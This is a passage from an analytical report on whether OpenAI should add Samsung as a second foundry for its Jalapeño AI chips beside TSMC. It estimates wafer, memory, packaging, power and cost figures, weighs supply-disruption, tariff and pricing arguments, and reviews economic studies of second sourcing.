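The companion die for external communication adds little to the number of wafers needed. Its size is not public, but if it measured 100 square millimetres and 80 percent of the dies were usable, the whole programme would need only about 430 extra wafers a month. A later processor could have two large dies in one package, as Nvidia's current ones do. Each package would then need twice as much silicon, but it would also use more power, so a gigawatt would power fewer packages. The number of wafers per gigawatt would therefore change much less than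 the number per package.

If OpenAI moved to 2nm, it would need a larger share of TSMC's capacity because TSMC makes fewer wafers at 2nm. TSMC's 2nm capacity is heading for 100,000 wafers a month (TechNode, *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers*, 2026). With the same die size and yields, OpenAI's 10-gigawatt plan would take 5 to 9 percent of that.

Eight million processors would therefore make OpenAI a medium-sized customer of TSMC's 3nm lines, not one with "massive" demand for wafers, though the order would be extraordinary for a company that has yet to put its first processor into service. To need a quarter of the mid-2026 capacity, OpenAI would have to install roughly 45 to 80 gigawatts of its own chips over the same three years.

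### A check against the memory order

Samsung's reported HBM4 supply gives an estimate of OpenAI's early volumes that doesn't depend on the 10-gigawatt plan or the power of a rack. The reported maximum for the second half of 2026 is about 2.8 million stacks, which would be enough for about 460,000 chips.

TSMC would need 11,000 to 19,000 wafers to make that many chips, using the same two yields. Over half a year, that is 1,800 to 3,200 wafers a month, or 1 to 2 percent of the 3nm capacity that TechNode reports. The 10-gigawatt plan requires an average of about 1.3 million chips every six months, so the memory would be enough for roughly a third of that number. A programme that begins slowly could well produce chips at this lower rate.

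The memory figure is more likely too high than too low, since Shan and colleagues thought in late August that OpenAI would have nothing beyond engineering samples of Jalapeño for some time. Neither the plan nor the memory report suggests that OpenAI's first chip alone would strain TSMC's 3nm lines.

### Memory and packaging

A second foundry gives OpenAI more finished chips only if processor dies are the bottleneck. Wei said in June that TSMC was not the only constraint. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying that supply restrictions "are everywhere". He said the AI industry also needed memory, packaging, testing, cooling and power, and that the growth in demand had caught the whole supply chain unprepared.

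For OpenAI, memory looks like a much tighter limit than wafers. Eight million chips with six stacks each would need 48 million stacks, or about 13.8 billion gigabits of HBM4, which is 4.6 billion gigabits a year over three years. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Allocates 50%+ of Pyeongtaek Foundry Capacity to HBM4 Base Die* (2026) cites a Korean report that Samsung's entire HBM4 output for 2026 would exceed 5.5 billion gigabits, with OpenAI as the third-largest recipient after Nvidia and AMD. The plan would take more than 80 percent of the HBM4 that Samsung expected to make in 2026, compared with 3 to 6 percent of TSMC's 3nm wafers.

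That comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, since OpenAI could also buy from SK Hynix and Micron, and all three companies are likely to expand. But TrendForce's August article says they have already committed their capacity through 2027. It adds that Nvidia, the largest buyer of this memory, was reportedly testing versions of an upcoming processor with less of it. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* also described Altman's dealings with Samsung as a search for memory during the shortage. If the memory makers' commitments do not include enough for OpenAI, extra processor dies from Samsung's foundry would sit in storage until the memory arrived.

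Samsung seems to use its memory to attract foundry customers, so it might give OpenAI a larger share of its HBM in return for an order for processors. There is no evidence of such a bargain. If one existed, OpenAI's reason for choosing Samsung would be a shortage of memory and would have little to do with TSMC's supply of wafers.

Packaging is also in short supply, though less so than memory. According to market talk reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), TSMC will reach at least 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027. These wafers are used to make the thin layer that connects the dies and the memory. TSMC cannot increase output quickly because the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

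Jalapeño's connecting layer has to be much larger than its main die because it also holds the six memory stacks. OpenAI has not published the layer's size. If it is about 2,200 square millimetres, the formula for dies gives 18 per wafer. The 10-gigawatt plan would then need about 12,000 CoWoS wafers a month, which is more than the number of processor wafers and about 6 percent of TSMC's expected CoWoS capacity in 2027. Any losses during packaging would increase the number of wafers needed.

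The argument from volume is stronger if Samsung both makes the processor dies and packages them, because that would relieve both shortages. If Samsung sent its dies to TSMC for packaging, they would join the same queue as TSMC's own, and OpenAI might not get any more finished chips.

### Power and money

OpenAI could also run short of electricity before it runs short of wafers. The Information compares ten gigawatts to the output of five Hoover Dams, and Shan and colleagues already think OpenAI is shorter of power than of money. In October, TSMC said it had sent its own teams to check on data-centre construction and power supply in the United States and that the findings were good. This is reassuring about cloud companies in general, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has power for 8 million processors of its own.

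The Information reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*, that OpenAI was discussing putting about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy, which the Japanese investor SoftBank controls. At 1.25 kilowatts each, that is about 240,000 chips, which would take 6,000 to 10,000 wafers. TSMC's 3nm lines can process that many in one or two days.

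These were only talks, and OpenAI also plans to put Jalapeño in data centres run by Microsoft and others. Still, 300 megawatts is 3 percent of the 10-gigawatt plan, so OpenAI would need more than thirty sites of that size to complete it in the three years left. For the next year or so, OpenAI may well need data centre space more than a second chip manufacturer.

OpenAI also has to pay for the chips. The Information reported in 2026 that the Broadcom deal had run into an $18 billion financing difficulty, and that the companies had announced it without having worked out how OpenAI would pay. Fortune (2025) noted at the time of the announcement that the deal included no investment or stock, unlike OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia and AMD, and described OpenAI as growing fast but unprofitable.

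The $18 billion presumably concerns only an early part of the programme, because divided among 8 million chips it would be $2,250 each, which seems too little for a large processor with six stacks of scarce memory. If OpenAI had trouble financing an early part, the later and larger parts will be harder to finance. Lack of money also counts more directly against a second foundry, since OpenAI would have to pay a second set of one-off design costs before it received any extra chips. But the financing trouble evidently did not stop the programme, because in December OpenAI was still looking for places to put the chips.

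### A new customer's place in the queue

The wafer estimate compares OpenAI's needs with everything TSMC makes at 3nm, but OpenAI can buy only what TSMC has not promised to someone else. Even 3 percent of that output is a lot if TSMC has no spare capacity, because TSMC would have to supply it from new factories or take it from an existing customer. The argument from volume is more persuasive when it is based on spare capacity, since OpenAI's orders then don't have to be massive.

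OpenAI has little bargaining power with TSMC on its own. Nvidia and Apple have been customers for many years and buy far more. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply-chain sources took the October call as a sign that TSMC was becoming more open about the bargaining power its lead gives it. TSMC also considers customers' finances when it plans capacity, so OpenAI, with an unproven chip and a publicly reported financing problem, might reasonably worry about how much capacity it would get.

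However, OpenAI goes to TSMC through Broadcom, a long-standing TSMC customer that also helps Google develop its AI processors. How much capacity OpenAI gets therefore depends partly on how many wafers Broadcom can obtain and how it divides them among its customers. Working through Broadcom probably gets OpenAI more capacity than it could obtain alone, but OpenAI may also have to compete with Google for Broadcom's share.

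If OpenAI installs Jalapeño where it would otherwise have used Nvidia's processors, which TSMC also makes, the total demand for TSMC's wafers may hardly change. But Nvidia could sell those processors to other companies, so it has no reason to give up its share of TSMC's capacity. OpenAI could avoid competing with Nvidia for that capacity by getting wafers from Samsung.

Even a small number of wafers from Samsung would be useful. If Samsung matched the yields in the table with a die of the same size, every 1,000 wafers a month would give OpenAI 24,000 to 42,000 processor dies. A year's output would be enough for about 0.4 to 0.6 gigawatts, more than the whole SB Energy project. A shortfall at TSMC of only 1,000 or 2,000 wafers a month would therefore matter to OpenAI, provided it had the memory and power to use the dies.

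Samsung could not easily make all of OpenAI's chips. According to TrendForce's March article, Samsung's Pyeongtaek foundry can process 30,000 wafers a month, and Samsung planned to use more than half of that capacity for its own HBM4 base dies. Samsung has other factories, and a 2nm processor would not use the same 4nm lines as the base dies. Even so, the 5,300 to 9,300 wafers a month that OpenAI needs would be a large order for a foundry of that size, but only a few percent of TSMC's 3nm output. At most, the shortage gives OpenAI a reason to buy some of its wafers from Samsung.

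A shortage of TSMC capacity would give OpenAI little reason to have both foundries make the same chip. OpenAI could get the same extra wafers by leaving the second generation with TSMC and giving the third to Samsung, without fitting one design to two factories. Dual sourcing would help only if OpenAI wanted more of one chip than a single foundry would sell it. That could happen if a new generation were so much better than the last that OpenAI no longer wanted to install the older one.

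## The argument from security of supply: one foundry can be interrupted

Even if TSMC had wafers to spare, OpenAI would still depend on it for every Jalapeño chip. An earthquake, a power failure, a blockade of Taiwan or a trade measure could stop that supply, and a second foundry could keep making some chips. In *OpenAI's Samsung Pivot*, Park (2026) gives this as the purpose of working with Samsung. OpenAI has not announced a second foundry, so it has not given this reason itself.

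The damage from an interruption would build up slowly. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so OpenAI would lose only the new ones it had planned to add. A stop of a few weeks would delay its growth a little, but one of a year or more would leave it far short of its plans. It could not easily buy replacements from Nvidia or AMD, since TSMC makes their AI processors too.

### How concentrated production is

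TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that Samsung had 5.9 percent, only slightly more than the Chinese foundry SMIC. Those shares include older chips that many companies can make. The Next Web puts TSMC's share of leading-edge chips above 90 percent.

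Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan. The United States, where OpenAI is building most of its data centres, had less than 10 percent of the world's wafer fabrication in 2024, down from 37 percent in 1990, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. Its share of advanced chips was smaller still. The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026) reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claim that American factories made under 2 percent of the cutting-edge chips Americans used when President Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Lutnick had a reason to pick a low starting point, since he was praising the administration's record, but the figure is plausible because TSMC's first Arizona factory had only just begun volume production.

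### A six-week stop in Texas

In February 2021, Samsung had to shut its foundry in Austin after a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas electricity grid. A chip factory cannot restart as soon as the power returns, because engineers have to check and recalibrate the machines and discard wafers that were ruined partway through. Output took about six weeks to return to normal, and the shutdown cost Samsung 300 billion to 400 billion won (roughly $270 million to $360 million at the time).

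At the average pace of OpenAI's 10-gigawatt plan, TSMC would make about 220,000 processors a month, so a six-week stop would leave OpenAI about 300,000 short. That is nearly 0.4 gigawatts of computing, but TSMC could make up some of it later. OpenAI could also protect itself by keeping six weeks of finished dies in storage. It would have to pay for the dies earlier, but it would not need a second design. Short interruptions are therefore a weak reason to hire a second foundry. The argument depends on long ones, such as a blockade or a war, which are much less likely but could last longer than any stock of chips.

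### Why the second source has to be running

A second foundry can replace lost chips quickly only if it is already making them and the customer has qualified its production line. Qualifying a line means testing that its chips work properly and last as long as they should.

Suppose TSMC stops for T months. OpenAI's second source can supply a share r of normal output, but only from d months after the stop begins. If T is longer than d, OpenAI's loss, measured in months of normal output, is:

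lost output = T − r × (T − d)

If TSMC restarts before the second source is ready, OpenAI loses all T months.

The table is based on Samsung supplying 30 percent of normal output, or roughly 1,600 to 2,800 wafers a month at the average pace of the 10-gigawatt plan. If Samsung is already producing the chip, the assumed delay is zero. If OpenAI has finished and tested the design but Samsung is not producing it, the assumed delay is nine months, because Samsung would have to find room for the order, process the wafers and get them packaged. That is shorter than the thirteen months OpenAI planned between Jalapeño's tape-out and its first racks, since the testing and corrections would already be complete. If OpenAI has prepared nothing, the assumed delay is 24 months, slightly longer than the time between Jalapeño's first RTL and its planned first racks.

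| Length of the stop at TSMC | Live second line | Finished but idle design | Nothing prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 months lost | 2 months lost | 2 months lost |
| 12 months | 8.4 months lost | 11.1 months lost | 12 months lost |
| 36 months | 25.2 months lost | 27.9 months lost | 32.4 months lost |

If TSMC stopped production for a year, the live line would save 3.6 months of output and the idle design less than one month. Even with the live line, OpenAI would lose most of its chips for that year. To do much better, OpenAI would have to give Samsung a larger share of its orders in normal years, or Samsung would have to expand production during the emergency.

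In a three-year stop, the idle design looks almost as good as the live line, because both produce the same amount once they are running and the gap never exceeds 2.7 months. This assumes that Samsung would still have room for OpenAI nine months into the crisis. Nvidia, Apple, AMD and the cloud companies would all be looking for a replacement for TSMC, and Samsung's advanced capacity is small. A customer with wafers already in production and a contract for more would be in a much better position than one with only a finished design. Without reserved capacity, r could be close to zero for the idle design.

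A running line at Samsung does not have to make the same chip as TSMC to protect OpenAI's supply. If Samsung made OpenAI's third generation while TSMC made the second, and both could run the same models, a stoppage at TSMC would still leave OpenAI with a supply of new processors. Dual sourcing, with both foundries making the same chip, would also let both versions use the same software and racks.

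### Where the chips would come from

The protection also depends on which factories the two foundries would use.

| Site | Foundry | Advanced production | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC | 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS packaging | Running |
| Phoenix, Arizona | TSMC | 4nm, then 3nm, then 2nm | 4nm running; 3nm from the third quarter of 2027; 2nm by the end of the decade |
| Japan | TSMC | 3nm | 2028 |
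| Brazos County, Texas | TSMC | 2nm or finer | Proposed, from 2031 |
| Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Samsung | 4nm, and 2nm for Broadcom | 4nm running; 2nm for Broadcom planned |
| Taylor, Texas | Samsung | 2nm | Trial production due in late 2026; volume perhaps in early 2027 |

The dates for Taylor are the least certain. They come from Park's article on the news site Forkast, which gives no source for them. The byline describes Park as a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI persona.

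Pyeongtaek is probably the more relevant Samsung site for OpenAI, because Samsung would make Broadcom's 2nm products there under the two companies' July memorandum, according to The Next Web. But it is not an obviously safe alternative to Taiwan, because it lies roughly 100 kilometres from the border with North Korea, and South Korea, like Taiwan, imports nearly all its fuel by sea. An earthquake in Taiwan would not affect Pyeongtaek, but a war over Taiwan could easily disrupt shipping to both Taiwan and South Korea.

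Taylor would avoid that risk, and its output would already be in the United States. But it is in the same part of Texas as the Austin factory that lost power in 2021, so OpenAI would be trading a small risk of a very long stoppage for a somewhat larger risk of a short one. That would be a good trade for a company that could store a few weeks' supply of chips.

### TSMC is spreading its own factories

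OpenAI might not need Samsung to get chips from outside Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona factory has been in volume production since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. The second factory is due to make 3nm chips, the generation Jalapeño uses. In 张's transcript of TSMC's October call, C.C. Wei says workers are installing its equipment and volume production should start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned.

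OpenAI could have a 3nm chip made at TSMC's Arizona factory without a second design, since the factory would use the same TSMC process. OpenAI would still have to qualify the chip on the new line, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) points out, but that is far less work than moving to another foundry's process. AMD has already validated one generation of its server processors at the Phoenix site. If OpenAI's second-generation chip uses 3nm and enters service around the start of 2028, the Arizona factory could make some of the first large batches.

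TSMC plans more sites in the United States. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that equipment is due to start arriving at the third Arizona factory in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on the fifth factory on 4 December 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists twelve planned TSMC chipmaking and packaging plants in the country, at a total cost of $265 billion.

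TSMC's plans for Texas are further off. Wei told analysts in October that TSMC had sent teams there to study possible sites. The company was also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in the state, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any such plant. In November, TSMC filed a proposal for its own $22.6 billion site in Brazos County, which would not produce chips until 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). OpenAI's 10-gigawatt programme is due to end before then, so Arizona is the relevant TSMC site.

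If OpenAI is worried mainly about an earthquake or a blockade, ordering some of its wafers from TSMC's Arizona plant looks cheaper than paying for a second design. Phoenix is also much farther from Taiwan than Samsung's site in Pyeongtaek is. The case for Samsung then depends on the risks that Arizona wouldn't cover.

One gap is advanced packaging, which TSMC does mostly in Taiwan. GeekRadar reports that TSMC started early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026 and has not said which chips the plant will handle or when. Until it opens, an interruption in Taiwan could leave OpenAI with working dies in Phoenix that TSMC could not package. Samsung could fill this gap only if it packaged the chips as well as making them.

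Arizona's capacity is another limit. TSMC says the whole campus will produce tens of thousands of wafers a month. If the second factory made 25,000 a month (an assumption, since TSMC does not publish the number), meeting all of OpenAI's average needs would take 21 to 37 percent of its output. Backing up 30 percent of those needs would take 6 to 11 percent, which Broadcom might well be able to arrange in advance. After a disaster in Taiwan, however, every large TSMC customer would want wafers from Arizona. TSMC also plans only five or six new plants abroad, besides the thirteen in Taiwan, so most of its production is likely to stay on the island.

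The Arizona factories also leave OpenAI dependent on one company. A contaminated chemical, a cyberattack or a fault in a new process could affect TSMC's plants in several countries at once, and a long blockade could cut Arizona off from the engineers in Taiwan who develop its processes. A commercial dispute with TSMC could also disrupt supply from all its plants. Samsung's foundry would protect OpenAI from all of these risks, but such failures have rarely stopped TSMC for long, and they alone probably wouldn't justify the cost of a second foundry. A stronger reply to the objection is that TSMC can't yet package chips in Arizona, though this reply will weaken once it can.

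### What American tariffs would change

A tariff would make OpenAI's chips more expensive but would not stop their delivery, and the current tariff probably does not raise their price either. The presidential proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) put a 25 percent duty on a narrow group of advanced chips from 15 January 2026 under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports to protect national security. The duty does not apply to chips for use in American data centres, where OpenAI plans to put most of its own. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that because of this exemption, $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026.

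The exemption may not last. The proclamation told the commerce secretary to report on the data-centre chip market by 1 July so that the president could decide whether to change the duty. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) noted in late August that the report was still unpublished. The proclamation also describes a second phase, with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in American production. In early September, Lutnick said that a broad tariff was coming and that companies committing to American manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

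TSMC already has a promise of favourable terms. Under a trade agreement that the United States and Taiwan signed in January, a Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. A company building a factory for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards.

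South Korea's position is less settled. The US trade representative has proposed tariffs that would raise the total rate on Korean goods to 15 percent, and has warned that the rate could reach 25 percent if talks about an oversupply of chips fail, as Yi (2026) writes in *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*. The proposal does not cover chips, because they fall under Section 232, as 안 (2026) explains in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*. In early December, Trump also threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent on companies without American factories, according to Lee (2026) in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. TSMC and Samsung's foundry both have American factories, so neither is an obvious target.

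Tariffs therefore give OpenAI little reason to have chips made in Pyeongtaek as well. If Washington ended the data-centre exemption, processors from Korea might face a higher duty than processors from Taiwan, depending on the terms Seoul obtained. Samsung's plant in Taylor would be a better hedge against tariffs, though OpenAI could get much the same benefit from TSMC in Arizona.

### What two foundries would still share

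Both versions of OpenAI's chip would need HBM, and much of the world's supply comes from South Korea. Lee summarizes the trade representative's findings that two Korean companies, evidently Samsung and SK Hynix, have more than 70 percent of the DRAM market. That figure covers all DRAM, not just HBM, but only one other company makes HBM in quantity. SK Hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package HBM, with mass production planned for the second half of 2029. That is close to the end of OpenAI's programme, and the plant would probably still use memory dies from Korea.

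TSMC and Samsung also both buy their most advanced lithography machines from ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers of a chip. An interruption at ASML would mainly delay new factories, since installed machines would keep working as long as ASML could service them and supply spare parts. Broadcom would presumably be the design partner for both versions of the chip, so a dispute over money between Broadcom and OpenAI could delay both. A mistake in OpenAI's RTL would also appear in both versions.

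Using Samsung for both memory and processors would add a further risk. Shan and colleagues think it likely that Samsung supplies all of Jalapeño's memory. If so, a long stoppage at its memory plants would already prevent TSMC from finishing OpenAI's chips, and processors from Samsung's foundry would not help because they need the same memory. The more of its processors OpenAI ordered from Samsung, the more it would also lose if the foundry failed or the two companies fell out.

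OpenAI could reduce this risk by qualifying a second memory supplier for the chips that TSMC makes. If those chips used SK Hynix's HBM4, whose base dies come from TSMC, they would not depend on Samsung. Samsung could make and package the other chips, and supply their memory, without relying on TSMC. A disaster in Taiwan would then stop only the TSMC chips, and a shutdown at Samsung would stop only the Samsung chips, but a war in Korea could still stop both.

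## The argument from price: a second foundry gives the buyer leverage

The leverage from a second foundry could save OpenAI money every year, even if nothing went wrong at TSMC. If OpenAI could move orders to Samsung, TSMC might charge less to keep them, or offer better terms, such as more capacity or faster delivery. OpenAI might not have to move many orders, as long as TSMC believed it would.

### What TSMC charges

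TSMC could afford to charge less. In the third quarter of 2026 its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 66.4 percent, 郑 reports. Its operating margin, which also subtracts research and overheads, was 58.7 percent. A year earlier, the two margins were 59.5 and 50.6 percent (TSMC, 2025). If TSMC had charged every customer 10 percent less in the latest quarter and its costs had been the same, its gross margin would still have been about 62.7 percent.

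TSMC will raise its base prices for advanced nodes by 5 to 10 percent from the start of 2027, according to a July report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*. Customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they originally requested will reportedly pay another 10 to 15 percent. J.P. Morgan expects prices for advanced nodes to rise by 8 to 10 percent, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026).

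TSMC does not comment on its prices, though a spokesperson told Reuters that its pricing was "strategic, not opportunistic". C.C. Wei joked to analysts about envying memory makers' 86 percent gross margin, but said TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices because its customers could not survive that.

All published wafer prices are estimates or leaks. TechPowerUp put a 3nm wafer at $20,000 or more in late 2024. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives rumoured prices of $30,000 for a 2nm wafer and $45,000 for one made on A16, the next node.

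### What Samsung charges

Ferreira, in *Samsung takes a scalpel to its 2nm wafer price tag*, repeated a September 2025 report that Samsung had cut its price for a 2nm wafer to $20,000, a third below TSMC's rumoured price. If both foundries got 42 usable dies from a wafer, Samsung's would cost about $240 less each. The saving would be smaller if Samsung's yield were lower, and OpenAI would have to weigh it against the one-off cost of a second design.

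That price dates from when Samsung was struggling to find customers. In July 2026 it raised prices for new 4nm orders by 10 to 15 percent for customers in the United States and China and by 5 to 10 percent for those in Taiwan, according to The Next Web's *Samsung hiked foundry prices up to 15%, with China paying the steepest*, which summarizes a Reuters report. It also raised 5nm prices by 10 to 15 percent. The report did not mention 2nm, so the $20,000 may still be roughly right, but a customer negotiating now should probably expect to pay more.

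The differences in price increases between countries are weak evidence that alternatives affect price. Chinese companies, which have few other foundries because of American export controls, accepted the steepest increases. Customers in Taiwan, where TSMC is based, got the smallest. But American customers can buy from TSMC too, and their increases were in the same range as those for China.

### Why a supplier might invite a rival in

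Economists studied second sourcing in the 1980s, when chip companies often licensed competitors to make their products. Intel, for example, let AMD make its processors because IBM wanted two suppliers for its personal computer. Two papers from that decade offer different explanations for why a company would help a competitor.

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) examines products that customers must pay to adopt. Once a computer maker has designed its machine around a chip, the chipmaker can raise the price, because switching would mean paying those setup costs again. A customer who expects this may never adopt the chip. The chipmaker can promise low prices, but it will be tempted to break the promise later. Licensing a rival to start selling the chip after customers have adopted it makes the promise believable, because competition will keep the price down. The chipmaker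 can then earn more in total despite sharing the market. Farrell and Gallini find that this works when the setup costs are large. When they are small, the monopolist can typically earn as much without any commitment.

A foundry customer does have large setup costs, because its design follows one foundry's rules, but the rest of the model fits TSMC badly. TSMC has more customers than it can serve, so it has no need to reassure them by bringing in Samsung, and it does not license its processes to Samsung. Intel could hand AMD a finished design, but here the buyer would bear the cost of creating competition, because OpenAI would have to pay to adapt its own chip to Samsung's process.

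*Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) considers a market where buyer and seller can write a price into a contract, but not quality, so a monopolist can let quality slip after winning the order. With two licensed suppliers, each has to keep quality up or lose business to the other. More customers then buy the product, which can make licensing worthwhile even if it raises the industry's costs.

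Parts of a foundry's service are hard to specify in advance, such as how quickly its engineers track down a defect or whose wafers go first when a machine breaks down. A second foundry could give OpenAI better service of this kind even if the price stayed the same. However, Shepard's buyers compare suppliers of one product, while the TSMC and Samsung versions of an OpenAI chip would differ in speed and power use. OpenAI would therefore find it harder to tell whether a problem came from the foundry or from the redesign.

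### When the first supplier has more experience

*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models the problem from the buyer's side. A government buys a new weapon from the company that developed it, then holds an auction in which a second producer can bid for the remaining units. The developer has an advantage because its costs have fallen with experience and the government doesn't know what they are.

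A common form of the experience curve is:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

If b is 0.32, the cost per unit falls by about 20 percent each time total output doubles. Suppose the developer and a second producer have the same curve, but the developer has made eight times as many units. That is three more doublings, so its cost per unit is about 51 percent of the second producer's. If the second producer can't go below $100 a unit, the developer can win the auction at $99 while spending about $51. The buyer has gained a ceiling on the price, but the ceiling depends on the second producer's cost. If the buyer still gives the second producer part of the order, the buyer pays for that company to learn what the developer already knows.

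Anton and Yao work out which production contracts cost the government least while getting the developer to reveal its true costs. If the developer reports high costs under such a contract, the government stops buying the new weapon and switches to an older alternative that costs even more. Without the threat of this switch, a developer with low costs could claim they were high and collect the difference.

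Like a weapon's developer, TSMC has more experience than its rival and does not disclose its costs for each product. But the developer has one main buyer, while TSMC can sell its capacity to many other companies. TSMC also learns from all its customers' wafers, so losing some of OpenAI's would hardly slow its progress. Threatening to use the costly alternative, canceling its own chip and buying more of Nvidia's, would not give OpenAI leverage either, because TSMC makes those as well.

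Later work is divided on whether buyers benefit. Riordan and Sappington (1989) modelled defence buying in *Second Sourcing* and found that a second source was often of limited value and in many cases left society worse off than a single one. Perry and Sákovics (2001) show in *Auctions for Split-Award Contracts* how splitting an order can raise the price when no new bidders enter. A company that loses the main contract can still win the smaller one, so it has less reason to bid low for the main one. This is a real risk for OpenAI because only two or three foundries could make a chip like its own.

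The evidence from actual purchases is more favourable. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, studied American tactical missiles and found that dual sourcing reduced what the government paid, after accounting for how officials chose which missiles to dual-source. But *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, an earlier study of missiles, found that savings on complex missiles appeared only by the seventh year. OpenAI plans to install all 10 gigawatts of its chips in little more than three years and to change designs along the way. The comparison with missiles is also loose because the Pentagon was not competing with other buyers for scarce factory capacity.

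### What a 10 percent cut would save

TechPowerUp and Wccftech reported likely increases of 4 and 3 percent over two years, which would raise the price of a 3nm wafer from $20,000 in late 2024 to about $21,400 in 2026. The increases planned for 2027 would raise it to between $22,500 and $23,600. The table uses a wafer price of $23,000 and the 24 and 42 usable dies per wafer assumed in the estimate of OpenAI's volume. The saving per chip is 10 percent of the wafer price divided by the number of usable dies.

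OpenAI's other costs are not public, so the table uses assumed costs of $600 for each of the six HBM4 stacks and $800 for packaging, testing and the companion die. The HBM4 figure may be low given how fast memory prices have risen.

| | 24 usable dies | 42 usable dies |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die | $958 | $548 |
| Finished component with memory and packaging | $5,360 | $4,950 |
| Saving per chip from a 10 percent cut in the wafer price | $96 | $55 |
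| Saving as a share of the finished component | 1.8 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Saving on 8 million chips | $770 million | $440 million |

This saving of hundreds of millions of dollars is the total for the whole programme, before subtracting the cost of a second design. If Samsung made 30 percent of the chips, TSMC's discount would apply only to the other 70 percent, and the saving would fall to between $310 million and $540 million.

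The saving looks even smaller compared with what AI companies pay for finished hardware. The Information reports that Broadcom is backing a $35 billion order of chips to give Anthropic a gigawatt of computing capacity. The wafers for a gigawatt of OpenAI's chips would cost $440 million to $760 million, or roughly 1 to 2 percent of $35 billion, so a 10 percent cut in the wafer price would save 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the total. Anthropic is buying different chips, and the price may cover more than the processors, but the comparison would have to be off by a factor of ten for wafers to be a large part of the bill.

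### Why TSMC might not give way

A buyer has leverage only if its departure would hurt the seller. While advanced wafers are scarce, TSMC could sell OpenAI's share to another customer, perhaps at the higher rate it plans to charge for extra capacity. Even if nobody took the wafers, the loss would be small. At the average pace of the 10-gigawatt plan, OpenAI would spend about $370 million to $640 million a quarter on wafers, roughly 1 percent of TSMC's third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion. Analysts cited by TrendForce expected Nvidia to provide about 22 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2026.

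Competition between the foundries is pushing prices up. Lee Min-hee, an analyst at BNK Investment & Securities, told Reuters that TSMC was full and raising its prices, that customers were therefore moving to Samsung and Intel, and that this shift had prompted Samsung to raise its prices too.

The shortage may not last, however. OpenAI would need about two years to get a second version of a chip into service, and by then TSMC will have opened several new factories. If demand for AI chips weakened, TSMC would have expensive plants to fill, and a customer with a working alternative could bargain hard. A second foundry makes more sense as preparation for that market than as a way to lower 2027 prices, which TSMC had already settled with its customers by the end of July. If Harrison Kim's remark in September was meant to put pressure on TSMC, which is only speculation, it came too late to affect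 those prices.

OpenAI can also get leverage more cheaply by asking both foundries to quote a price for each new generation before it commits to a node and pays for a layout. Lewis and Yildirim found that a credible threat to replace a supplier can lower prices even when switching is costly, so OpenAI may benefit without ever giving Samsung an order. Dual sourcing would add leverage only after tape-out, by letting OpenAI shift production of the same chip if one foundry raised its price.

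A customer that splits its orders could also lose priority at TSMC. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC's prices depend on how much a customer buys and on the relationship, and splitting an order could weaken OpenAI's position on both. There is no public evidence that TSMC punishes customers for using Samsung. Nvidia's chief executive said in March that Samsung would make the company's new AI inference processor, and analysts still expected Nvidia to become TSMC's largest customer in 2026. But OpenAI lacks the protection Nvidia has as a customer TSMC can hardly risk offending.

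### Broadcom's place in the bargaining

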